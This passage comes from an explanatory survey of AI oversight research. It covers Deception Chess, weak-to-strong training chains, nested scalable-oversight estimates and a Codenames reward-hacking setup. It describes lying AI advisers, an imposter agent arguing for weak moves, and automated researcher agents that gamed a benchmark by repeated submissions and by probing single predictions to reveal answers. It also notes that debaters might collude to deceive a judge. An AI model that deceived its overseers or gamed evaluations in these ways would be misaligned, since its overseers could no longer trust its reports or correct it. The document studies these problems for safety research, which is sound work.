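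The decisive mistake doesn't fit that explanation well. White refuted it in one move, which a judge who only counts pieces could have checked with a little time. The game is therefore better evidence of haste than of arguments too deep for a beginner.

A beginner would probably have lost to Komodo 10 even without advice, so the loss does not show that the liars did harm. Another reader traced this problem to Zane's requirement that B be stronger than A, which does not seem to have been part of Yudkowsky's suggestion. If lying advisers made a player lose to a weaker opponent, that would be much more damning.

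Another suggestion was for the player to face an equally strong program ten times, so that about five wins would be normal. Even then, luck alone would produce eight or more wins about 5% of the time. Zane had hoped to run many games, but *Deception Chess* stopped after these two.

### Is a beginner's confusion noise?

Zane listed the short time limit and Max's trouble with notation as confounders, meaning outside factors that could distort the result. A reader objected that they were part of what the experiment should measure. The reader argued that people who ask AI systems for help with alignment will also be short of time and confused about the rules, so good advisers would have to anticipate and prevent their errors.

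Another user, Bezzi, accepted this for the time limit but not for the notation. Almost every move in chess is bad, so a player who keeps making the wrong move by accident would lose even with three honest advisers. Bezzi compared the experiment to giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written code, which nobody would do with a task as important as alignment. The reader replied that today's experts might understand the skills needed to align a superintelligence about as well as the grandmother understands programming.

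Zane sided with Bezzi, arguing that people would be confused about which actions to take but not about their goals. The reader also pointed out that dishonest advisers can make ordinary confusion worse. An honest adviser might want to explain the notation but hesitate for fear of looking like a liar wasting time. Conor did explain some of it during the opening.

A control game with three honest advisers could settle part of this dispute, but neither of Zane's games had one. If beginners also lost most of their games with honest advisers, their losses with lying advisers would be weak evidence about deception. If they usually won, the confusion would matter mainly because liars can exploit it.

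### Playing the position out

In the Go argument for debate, a novice judges a move by watching two strong programs play the game to the end. A LessWrong user proposed the same method for Deception Chess. Before each move, the advisers would play full games against each other from the current position, and the player would copy the choices of whoever won most often. A liar could win these games only by playing good moves, so the player would get good moves even if the winner was a liar. A faster version would let the advisers bet on the position and settle the bets by playing it out.

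Zane ruled out both ideas because nobody can first try a plan for aligning superintelligent AI on a distant galaxy, see whether the galaxy survives, and then decide what to do on Earth. The rules had to forbid test games so that chess would resemble that situation.

The user replied that such a ban would be hard to enforce because there is no clear boundary between playing a game and arguing about a move. If one adviser says that a rook move loses to a knight capture, another answers that a queen move then wins, and the first names a defence, they have already played several moves of a test game. The user suggested allowing each adviser only one recommendation and perhaps one answer to a question. Zane was open to this or to a shorter time limit, but expected that real advisers would have some discussion and that the world would be too complex for it to work as a test game.

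If a player won by listening to long exchanges of moves, the win might show only that the player had used the advisers as a simulator. But removing the exchanges would also remove the rebuttals that are supposed to make debate work.

Even playing positions out has limits when the programs make mistakes. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, a blog post about combining the advice of several chess programs, starts with a program that plays perfectly except in one unknown position. Alice, who cannot evaluate positions herself, can still play perfectly with its help, if every game ends in a win or a loss:

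1. She asks the program for a move.
2. For every legal move, she makes the program play both sides to the end of the game.
3. If the recommended move loses and another move wins, she switches to the winning move. Otherwise she follows the recommendation.

If the program is wrong about the current position, it has no errors left for later ones, so the results of the trial games are correct. If its error is in one of the trial games instead, the misleading result can make Alice switch only when she was already losing. With 30 legal moves and 80 further moves per game, the trial games take about 2,400 program moves for each decision.

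The puzzle gets harder when Alice has two programs and does not know which is perfect. She can still solve it if the other program makes at most two errors, both on the same line of play. The post leaves open whether she can solve it when the errors are unrelated or more numerous. The program's errors are accidental, unlike those of a lying adviser, who can choose where to go wrong.

### Debates about a single move

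Testing players on a single move is one way to keep them from learning during the game which advisers are honest. A reader of Zane's report suggested using positions that puzzle weak players but have an answer that strong players agree on. Zane planned a series of isolated puzzles, and Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried the idea on the forum's readers that same November.

Willis wrote the arguments for two imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive, in each of two chess positions. In one, readers saw a finished debate. The stronger move was a queen retreat, but a reader rated 2100 preferred the deceptive adviser's recommendation, a queen exchange. He or she called the honest adviser's objection to the exchange, which was Willis's sincere opinion, "total nonsense". A reader rated 1900 and a rusty player at about 1450 also chose the exchange. The rusty player had first favoured the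 honest adviser but could not follow its longest sequence of moves.

These verdicts are weak evidence that the deception worked because, as Willis later acknowledged, both moves left Black better off. Another reader guessed correctly, partly for a reason unrelated to the arguments. The queen retreat looked less natural, so the reader suspected that Willis had needed a computer to find it.

The choice mattered more in the other position, where an engine valued the honest adviser's move at a two-pawn advantage and the deceptive adviser's at a two-pawn deficit. The player rated about 1450 questioned both advisers at length, became 75% confident in the deceptive one and played the losing move. Afterwards the player said they had asked mostly about one reply to that move and had never tested the reply that refuted it.

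Willis had each adviser answer only the questions it was asked, without responding to the other adviser. This made the exchange closer to double consultancy than to debate. The honest adviser could challenge the weak point in the liar's argument only if the player happened to ask about it, so the player's error is not evidence against debates in which the advisers can rebut each other.

Land, a strong tournament player, described a similar game in which advisers discuss moves in a fixed position and the correct answer is hidden from the player until afterwards. In Land's experience of teaching, students often miss a winning move because they never think of it, not because they consider and reject it. A liar could therefore recommend a weak move by comparing it with even weaker ones. Land also suggested leaving the liars out of some rounds, which would be a useful control because ordinary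 human advice often looks deceptive when a strong opponent punishes it.

### Many small edges or a few blunders?

Muireall, another LessWrong user, proposed measuring something simpler before adding any deception: how well can a weak player choose between two honest chess engines of different strengths? Muireall described a version that one person could run alone:

1. Play many games with advice from one engine and work out the combined rating of player and engine.
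2. Repeat this with stronger and stronger engines.
3. Play with two engines at once, without knowing which is stronger.
4. Repeat with other pairs, and compare each result with the ratings for the two engines separately.

In one condition, the player would see only the engines' chosen moves and scores. In another, the player would see the engines' planned continuations. In a third, the player could use the engines freely, including having them play each other. Comparing the conditions would show how much explanations and playing out positions add to a bare recommendation.

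Suppose a player reaches 1600 with advice from the weaker engine and 2000 with advice from the stronger one. With advice from both, a player who can tell them apart should come close to 2000. A guessing player's rating depends on what decides chess games. If many small advantages add up, following each engine half the time should give a rating near 1800. If a few blunders decide most games, the rating should be closer to 1600, because following the weaker engine at half of the critical moments is enough to lose often.

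The same distinction affects how much a judge can learn from one move. If a game consisted of 30 independent contests, one per move, the effect of skill would grow with the number of moves, but the effect of luck only with its square root. A single move would then be about 5.5 (√30) times worse than a whole game at showing who is stronger. A 300-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.85 over a game, but on one move it would be equivalent to a 55-point lead, which gives about 0.58. If rare blunders decide games instead, a few moves reveal nearly as much as a whole game and the rest reveal almost nothing.

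One capture decided Game 2, so it looks like the kind of game that is decided by rare blunders. In such games, a liar needs to mislead the player only once and can give honest advice the rest of the time. If small advantages decided games, the liar would have to give bad advice repeatedly, which would leave more evidence.

Some evidence already comes from freestyle chess, in which people may consult several programs during a game. *Playing Chess With the Devil* reports that people far below master strength had beaten strong programs by choosing between moves that different programs recommended. But these players could test the suggestions by exploring further moves, and their programs were not designed to mislead them.

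Muireall also asked whether ratings of 1800 and 2100 would be easier to tell apart than ratings of 2700 and 3300, and whether players might favour the worse engine because it agreed with them more often. But Muireall was not keen to run the experiment and doubted that any chess result would change people's minds about larger questions of AI risk.

### Chess oracles

Two years before Zane's games, *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed training AI systems to give honest and dishonest chess advice. An oracle here is an AI system that can affect the world only by sending messages. The player would have a single oracle that was either friendly or trying to make the player lose. The player would know the probability of each but not which kind of oracle it was.

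Miller and colleagues suggested using self-play, the method DeepMind had used for AlphaZero, to train four programs: the player, its opponent, a friendly oracle and a hostile one. The opponent would train separately so that it did not learn to exploit the oracles' presence. To see whether the player used the advice, researchers would have the player choose a move before receiving it, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed.

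The main result would be the lowest probability of an oracle being friendly at which the player still listens to it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for AI safety than one of 20%. Researchers would have to leave out nearly hopeless positions, where even a probable liar's advice is worth following because the player has little to lose.

A simpler game shows when an oracle can prove that it is friendly. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and the oracle recommends a door each time. If one door hides 10 points, another hides 2, and the rest are empty, a friendly oracle recommends the 10-point door first. A hostile oracle would not copy this, because it would give the player 10 points to gain trust and could then withhold only 2. So if the player follows the first recommendation and finds the 10 points, the oracle must be friendly.

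The game could also include a trap that takes 100 points from the player, but only if it is behind the second door opened. A hostile oracle would then give away 10 points to earn enough trust to lead the player into the trap. It could copy anything a friendly oracle might do to prove itself. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium, in which the two types behave alike and the player cannot tell them apart.

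Chess resembles the version of the door game with a trap whenever one blunder can lose the game. But giving good advice hurts the liar more in chess than in the door game. Miller and colleagues warned that a hostile oracle might build trust so well that the player reached a winning position and no longer needed help, which is roughly what happened to Aphyer in Game 1.

Another LessWrong user outlined a chess version of artificial sandwiching, in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. The weak model would play against itself while taking advice from an expert model that sometimes gives bad moves, then train on those games. The experiment would succeed if the weak model reached the expert's strength.

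The user suggested either making the expert's bad moves random or training a separate model to lose in ways a weak player would miss. Random errors tend to cancel out over many games, so they would mostly test whether the weak model can learn from noisy data. The user recognised this and preferred the model trained to lose subtly, which is also closer to Zane's liars.

### How well language models play

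A reader later commented on Zane's report, suggesting that all five participants be replaced with language models that could consult chess programs of various strengths. This would make it practical to run hundreds of games, but the models would need to understand chess well enough to explain a move, and general-purpose models were still poor players in mid-2026.

In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of leading models played 40 games. The models received the position and the previous moves but no list of legal moves, and a model that made four illegal attempts in a row lost the game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 1297 and o3 at 1009. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 236. The scale sets the weakest model at zero, so these ratings cannot be compared with human ones.

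*ChessBench* (2026), a July analysis credited to the chatbot Claude, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the highest rating, 1149. If the scales are comparable, that is between the ratings of Alex and the program Alex beat. The analysis also scores legal play by multiplying the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.81, so up to 19% of its games may have contained an illegal move.

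Language models play chess much better when they are trained specifically for it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2630 for a Llama model trained on chess, which would make it stronger than most grandmasters. But a model that chooses strong moves may not be able to explain them to a beginner.

A general model could take its moves from a chess engine and write the explanations itself. Zane had barred human advisers from using engines because they might not understand the reasons for the moves they recommended, and a language model could have the same problem. If it included impossible moves in an honest explanation, a judge might think it was lying rather than mistaken.

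### An automated test with one imposter

No automated test with a weak player and mostly dishonest advisers appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest experiment is in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026). Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played against the chess engine Stockfish, set to a rating of 2200. On each turn, the agents received four moves from Stockfish, ranging from best to worst, with no indication of their quality. They analysed the moves, discussed them and voted. In some conditions, one agent was an imposter that argued for a weak move.

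The table gives the median evaluation of the final position over 20 games, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Positive numbers favour the agents.

| Condition | Median final score |
|---|---|
| One agent deciding alone | 0 |
| Four honest agents | +198 |
| Four honest agents, warned of a possible imposter | +46.5 |
| Strongest imposter, no warning | −284.5 |
| Strongest imposter, agents warned | +145 |
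| Strongest imposter, outside detector reports its suspicions | +30.5 |
| Strongest imposter, outside detector removes suspects | +262 |

One imposter among four agents turned a clear advantage into a clear disadvantage. Warnings made results worse when everyone was honest, because agents accused each other and sometimes themselves. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that a separate detector should look for imposters, rather than the agents themselves. But a simple warning improved the result by more than 400 centipawns when the strongest imposter was present, so the conclusion depends partly on how common imposters are. Warned agents also scored better with an imposter than without one, which suggests that medians of 20 games are quite noisy.

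The detector worked best when it removed suspected imposters without telling the other agents. When it reported its suspects to them, they became more likely to follow the majority. Honest agents who had backed the best move against the majority abandoned it 31% of the time when there was no imposter or warning, and 85% of the time when they saw the detector's report.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 1149 in *ChessBench*, but in this experiment a single agent played competitively against an opponent set to 2200. The ratings come from different scales, but the list of four moves probably explains most of the gap, since it always included the best move and never an illegal one. This fits Alex's experience that judging suggested moves is easier than finding them.

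But the voters in this experiment were copies of the same model as the imposter, so none of them had to judge a more capable adviser. For oversight, this is the most important difference from Deception Chess. The honest agents also outnumbered the liar three to one. An automated version of Zane's game would need to give the decision to a weaker model and make most of its advisers dishonest.

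## Chess puzzles and a counting game: passing oversight up a chain

Recursive reward modelling works only if mistakes don't build up as oversight passes up a chain of increasingly strong models. To study this with games, some researchers trained chains of models on chess puzzles, with each model learning from the answers of a weaker one. Others measured single contests between an overseer and a model trying to evade it, then calculated how often oversight would succeed across a whole chain of such contests.

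### A weak teacher and a strong student

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small language model stand in for the human supervisor of a much larger one. Their method had three steps:

1. They trained the small model, the teacher, on questions with known answers.
2. The teacher answered new questions, and the large model, the student, learned from those answers, mistakes included.
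3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers.

The copy's score shows what the large model can do with perfect supervision, so it serves as a ceiling for the student. The main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

If the teacher solves 30% of the puzzles and the ceiling is 70%, a student that solves 50% has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would solve 30% and recover none of it. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would outperform its teacher because a large model may already be able to do the task, in which case the teacher only has to bring that ability out.

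The chess puzzles came from Lichess. Each one has a position and a best line of play, and the model had to give the first move of that line. It was given only the list of moves that had led to the position, not the board itself. The teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the student, and the researchers tested both on 5,000 more. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had already been trained on many chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. Those records contain the moves people played, which are often not the best ones.

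Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the share of the performance gap they recovered depended heavily on the difference in model size. With the smallest teachers, students recovered almost none of the gap. When the teacher was only a little smaller than the student, the share could exceed 40%. For any given teacher, the share fell as the student grew. Training on labels from very weak teachers made some students worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

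Larger students did better on 22 language tasks, such as answering questions about a text, and the largest often recovered more than half of the gap. The results were poorest when students had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Predicting preferences is a reward model's job, so this test is the closest of the three to real oversight.

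The students learned some of their teachers' mistakes. They often agreed with the teacher on more questions than the teacher answered correctly, which is possible only if they shared some wrong answers. If a teacher is right on 40% of the puzzles and the student agrees with it on 60%, the two must give the same wrong move on at least 20%. Larger students agreed with their teachers less.

### Passing the labels through models of intermediate size

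Since small gaps gave better results in chess, Burns and colleagues tried replacing one large step with three smaller ones. They placed two models of intermediate size between the teacher and the final student. Each model learned from the one below it, then labelled puzzles for the one above. Every step used 50,000 fresh puzzles, so a model could not repeat the labels it had learned.

The chain recovered more of the gap than direct training did, especially for the largest students. With the chain, accuracy kept rising as the student grew, whereas it had levelled off with direct training. Errors did not build up enough to cancel the benefit of the smaller steps.

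The same method gave only small gains in early trials on the language tasks, and none on predicting people's preferences. Students had not done worse on those tasks when the gap was larger, so dividing it could help little. A chain of this kind helps only if short steps work better than long ones, which in this study was true of the chess puzzles but not of the task most like oversight.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, returned to chess puzzles with a chain of Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The largest model scored 38.1% when it learned directly from the smallest. Adding the intermediate models in an ordinary chain raised its score by only one point, to 39.1%.

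The chain worked much better when the researchers filtered the labels at each step. Their filter is a small network that uses the teacher's internal activity at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. In a test with the smallest teacher, about 95% of the chess labels the filter kept were correct. With filtering, the final model scored 48.2%, higher than the same model scored after training on true answers.

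Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher's filtered labels could work better for training than the official answers because the filter selects easier examples, which are better to learn from first, and because some official answers were not the best ones available. But the filter needs training on examples with known answers. For general knowledge and mathematics, the researchers could train it on one set of questions and use it on another. It became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. An overseer who has no reliable answers for any similar task could not build such a filter.

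Neither study tests recursive reward modelling or debate. No assistant helped the teacher, and no rival model criticised the student's moves. The teacher only supplied its own answers and never judged the student's work, so the experiments don't use the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. Burns and colleagues try to get good results from poor supervision, and they describe this as complementary to scalable oversight, which tries to improve the supervision itself.

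They also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, the students' training data included games by strong players, so it already contained the skill the teacher had to bring out. A superhuman system may have abilities that no human text displays, and these could be harder to bring out. Second, future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think, which would make it easier for them to learn a human supervisor's mistakes. The students in this study had no comparable practice at predicting small models.

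### Automated researchers and the 97% result

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers, the kind on which students had recovered least in 2023.

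Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents then worked for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 0.97. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

Several of the successful methods, like the chess filter, relied on working out which of the teacher's labels to trust. One, which recovered 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. Another, which recovered 0.75, kept the half of the labels that best matched how the student already grouped similar examples.

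The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new data. The agents could not see the test answers, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well. Some trained the same model many times from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others changed a single prediction and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. In the mathematics tests, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test in ways like these.

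The researchers also tested the methods on other tasks, which is a fairer test. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where it still did about twice as well as the human-tuned method. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The researchers also took a method that had originally recovered 0.78 and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

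Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The score depends on true answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman system. In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, some of the same researchers (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) hid one benchmark from the agents entirely and had a monitor check the agents' code before each run.

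The result is strong evidence that better single-step methods exist, at least for small models. It provides little evidence about chains, because the agents never used a student to teach a stronger model.

### Overseers and adversaries with separate ratings

Experiments with labels show how well a strong model can learn from a weak one, but not how often a weak overseer would stop a stronger model that was trying to get past it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats that problem as a game between an overseer and an adversary. The researchers had language models play one another in both roles and recorded how often each overseer won.

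The researchers gave every model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model can be good at catching lies but poor at telling them. They chose the ratings that made the Elo formula match the recorded results as closely as possible. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

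They expected the relationship to have three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game properly, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its game rating rises in a straight line with its general rating. Eventually it plays as well as the game allows, and further ability brings no benefit. In the middle phase,

game rating = E₁ + m × (g − g₁),

where g is the model's general rating, g₁ is the rating at which it starts to improve, E₁ is its game rating up to that point, and m is the slope. With a slope of 1, each extra point of general rating adds one point to the game rating. With a slope of 2 it adds two points, and with a slope of 0 it adds nothing.

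### Counting to 21

The researchers first tested the three-phase curve on a game with a known solution. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then adding 5 minus whatever the opponent just added, which brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. If the opponent adds 3 to a count of 6, for example, the first player adds 2 to reach 11.

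Each language model played the game by writing a short program that read the previous moves and returned the next one. The researchers played the programs against each other, and a program that crashed or took more than five seconds lost.

As expected, the weakest models' ratings stayed low, those of mid-range models rose with general ability, and those of the strongest levelled off once their programs used the winning strategy. The strongest models had higher ratings for going first than for going second, as they should in a game the first player can always win. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve well. The researchers think this may be because Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect which answers people like, not only how capable a model is.

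This game involves no oversight, so it tests only the shape of the curve. But it does show that once both sides reach their limit, the rules determine who wins, and extra intelligence cannot help the losing side. In an oversight game, that would be good if the rules favoured the overseer but very bad if they favoured the adversary.

### Mafia and debate

In Mafia, the five villagers are the overseers and the hidden killer is the adversary. Each night the killer eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors hold three rounds of discussion and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they remove the killer, and the killer wins if the two sides become equal in number.

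The villagers had the steeper slope. If the slope were 1.5 for overseers and 0.5 for adversaries, for example, and both players became 100 points stronger in general, the overseer's game rating would rise by 150 and the adversary's by 50, a net gain of 100 points for the overseer. The overseer may still lose if the adversary starts with a large lead, so a good oversight game gives overseers both a high starting level and a steep slope.

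Mafia is easier for the overseers than real oversight because they outnumber the adversary five to one and know that exactly one player is lying. Someone supervising an AI system would not know in advance whether it was trying to deceive them.

In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the two debaters together counted as the adversary. The debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge won by choosing the correct one. The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The judges' rating rose with general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions. Ratings were mostly flat for both roles on a fourth set, BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a text.

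Stronger models may be more persuasive even though the line for debaters is flat. One of the two debaters always argued for the truth, so any gain in persuasiveness helped both sides. The researchers expected this result and consider it promising for debate. The result depends on the debaters really opposing each other, and the researchers note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

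### How often a whole chain succeeds

Each game measured a single step of oversight. The researchers call a chain of these steps nested scalable oversight, or nested oversight for short. They assumed that every step has to succeed, so they estimated the chain's probability of success by multiplying the probabilities for each step. The first overseer is a trusted model, and the target is a stronger model it needs to control. The chain divides the difference in general ability between them into n equal steps. If the overseer wins a step, the model it was overseeing becomes the trusted overseer for the next one.

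Two gaps determine the result. The general gap, G, is how far the target is ahead of the first overseer in general rating. The domain gap, D, is how far the target's rating as an adversary in the game is ahead of the first overseer's rating as an overseer. If both slopes are 1, the probability that the whole chain succeeds is

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))]ⁿ.

The part in square brackets is the Elo formula applied to one step. When the overseer and adversary have the same general ability, the overseer leads by G − D points in the game. In each step, the adversary's general ability is G/n points higher than the overseer's, which reduces that lead by G/n points.

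If the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0, an overseer would lead an equally able adversary by 400 points and win about 91% of the time. But the target is 400 points more able than the first overseer, which cancels that lead.

| Steps | Overseer's lead in each step | Success in each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
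| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.5% |

A second step helps because it halves the distance each overseer has to bridge. Each step's chance of success rises from 50% to 76%, and two successes at 76% are more likely than one at 50%. A third step raises that chance only to 82%, too little to make up for the added risk of failure. Even with infinitely small steps, no overseer could win more than 91% of the time, so a long enough chain almost always fails.

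Dividing the gap helps only if the game favours the overseer. If the domain gap is also 400, an overseer and an adversary of equal ability are evenly matched. One step then succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps only 5.8%, because each overseer is still more likely to lose than to win. The researchers proved that a single step is always best in an evenly matched game of this kind.

The formula also shows how quickly success falls as the target gets stronger. If the game stays the same but the target is 800 points ahead in general ability, a slope of 1 also raises the domain gap from 0 to 400. The best chain then has four steps and succeeds 33% of the time, the same as completing the best 400-point chain twice in a row (57.7% × 57.7%). Every further 400 points multiplies the chance by 0.577.

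### Results for the four games

The researchers then replaced the slopes of 1 with the ones they had measured and looked for the best number of steps in each game. For a general gap of 400 points, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Success of the best chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games comes partly from the scoring. A judge who picks one of two answers at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. As the gap grows, the estimate for debate levels off near 50%, while the others approach zero at a gap of about 1,000 points. A result of 51.7% is therefore barely better than chance and doesn't show that debate would control a model 400 points stronger than its judge.

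All four success rates are also far below what other industries accept. Even the debate chain would fail about half the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives the American limits as fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for civilian aircraft and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor.

### What the estimates assume

These percentages are calculated from single games, since nobody ran a chain. The tested models' Chatbot Arena ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so an estimate for a 400-point gap relies on the fitted lines continuing past the data. The researchers assumed that neither side would level off, although levelling off occurred in the counting game.

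Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of ability. If people vote for a friendly style, a model can raise its general rating without getting better at either role, which would make the measured slopes too shallow. The chain formula would then use the wrong slopes and divide the gap into steps that are equal in rating but not equally difficult for the overseers.

The adversaries were ordinary models given a prompt, such as one telling the killer in Mafia to mislead the villagers. None had been trained to do this well. The researchers would have preferred to train them, but couldn't train the many models that developers keep private. One model refused to play Wargames so often that they left it out. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment on misleading human judges suggests that a model trained to deceive might win more often than these did. Its advantage might also grow faster with ability.

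Multiplying the probabilities assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. If each of two steps succeeds 76% of the time, the chain could succeed anywhere from 52% of the time, if the steps never fail on the same occasions, to 76%, if they always do. The formula gives 57.7%. Overseers in a real chain would probably have related weaknesses, since each would help to train the next. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that similarity between models is a problem for oversight. It attributes the gains of weak-to-strong training to complementary knowledge, meaning that the teacher and the student know different things. Two models with the same blind spots can learn less from each other, and the second may approve the errors that the first missed.

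A more serious problem with treating the steps as separate is that the calculation assumes a model that loses to its overseer becomes a trustworthy overseer itself. Catching a killer in Mafia does not make that player honest. In a real chain, developers would have to train the stronger model using the overseer's verdicts, and the training might remove only the faults the overseer could see. None of the games includes this training, so the formula leaves out the part of recursive reward modelling where errors could pass from one agent to the next.

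The assumption that one failure ruins the whole chain may be too strict for honest mistakes. In the chess experiments, every teacher gave some wrong answers, but the students learned to play better than their teachers. The assumption is more reasonable for deliberate deception, because a hostile model that deceived its overseer would control the verdicts at the next step.

If a failure is permanent, even a fairly reliable chain becomes dangerous when developers have to use it repeatedly. The researchers measure this with a "control half-life", the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. With a 1% chance of failure per chain, it takes 69 chains to reach that point. With the 42.3% chance of failure in the two-step example, it takes two, since the chance that both succeed is 33%.

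## Codenames: training an agent under a flawed overseer

The games behind the nested-oversight estimates didn't train an agent on the judge's verdicts, so they couldn't show what an agent learns from a flawed judge. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) included this training, using language models in a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The researchers chose the flaws of the judge, which the paper calls an overseer.

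### The game

Codenames players form teams of two. One player gives a single-word clue that links several words on a board, and the other tries to pick out those words (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024, *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*).

The study used only the first clue of a Codenames game. Each board has six good words and four bad ones, and the agent gives one clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it picks a bad one. The agent's true score is the number of good words guessed before that.

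The program measures similarity with word embeddings, lists of numbers that are alike for words with related meanings. If sim(c, w) is the similarity between clue c and word w, the true score is the number of good words g for which

sim(c, g) > the highest sim(c, b) of any bad word b.

Here is an invented board with the clue "ocean":

| Good word | Similarity | Bad word | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
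| Wave | 0.80 | River | 0.60 |
| Ship | 0.72 | Train | 0.35 |
| Whale | 0.66 | Piano | 0.20 |
| Salt | 0.50 | Pepper | 0.10 |
| Glass | 0.30 | | |
| King | 0.15 | | |

The program guesses "wave", "ship" and "whale", then picks "river" and stops, so the true score is 3.

The game suits this kind of experiment because a computer can generate any number of boards and work out the true score of every clue. The judge is a short program, so the researchers know exactly what it will overlook.

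### The judge's flaws

The judge can only ask which of two words is more similar to the clue. A sound judge finds the bad word closest to the clue and counts the good words that are closer still, which gives the true score. The researchers also wrote three flawed versions:

- **Lazy:** the judge skips two of the six good words, so its score may be too low. If it skips "whale" and "king", it gives "ocean" a 2.
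- **Negligent:** the judge ignores two of the four bad words, so its score may be too high. If it ignores "river" and "piano", it also counts "salt" and gives a 4.
- **Biased:** the judge halves the similarity of two bad words. If these are "river" and "piano", "river" drops to 0.30 and the judge again gives a 4.

The study compares these flaws to those of a person reviewing a proposed law. The reviewer might not think through all its benefits, might miss a legally significant detail, or might be too attached to certain provisions to judge them fairly.

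### The training protocols

In the base protocol, the judge estimates each clue's score without help, and the agent receives this estimate as its reward. This is like ordinary reward modelling, except that it needs no reward model because the judge can score every clue.

The consultancy protocol makes the agent argue for its clue:

1. The agent gives a clue and lists its targets, the good words it expects the program to guess.
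2. The judge decides whether the program would guess all of them.
3. If the judge accepts the list, the agent earns more for a longer one.

The agent chooses what to argue for, so this is closer to open consultancy than to standard consultancy. The judge no longer has to search through the good words, so a lazy judge does as well as a sound one.

The critiques protocol adds a second model:

1. The agent gives a clue and a list of targets.
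2. A critic makes three objections, each claiming that the program would guess a certain bad word before a certain target.
3. The judge checks the objections and rejects the list if at least one is right.
4. The agent and the critic train at the same time.

If the agent lists "salt" as a target for "ocean", the critic can object that "river" is closer, and the judge can confirm this with one comparison. A negligent judge does as well as a sound one because the critic does the searching. A biased judge still gets this comparison wrong because it halves the similarity of "river" and concludes that "salt" is closer.

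The researchers describe the critiques protocol as roughly a debate with one turn. It also matches the second level of recursive reward modelling, in the variant where Leike and colleagues train all the agents together. With only one objection, debate and recursive reward modelling are nearly the same, so the experiment cannot show which is better. The base and consultancy protocols match neither proposal, since they have no second system to help the judge.

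Turning a yes-or-no verdict into a reward proved difficult. If an accepted list earns one point per target and a rejected list earns nothing, an agent with three certain targets should add a fourth only if that target is more than 75% likely to be right, because a mistake loses all the points. Agents trained with this reward listed only one word. The researchers instead made the reward grow roughly exponentially with the length of the list. In a simplified version, each extra target multiplies the reward by r, so adding one is worthwhile whenever its chance of being right is above 1/r, however long the list is.

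### Rewarding the agent for fooling the judge

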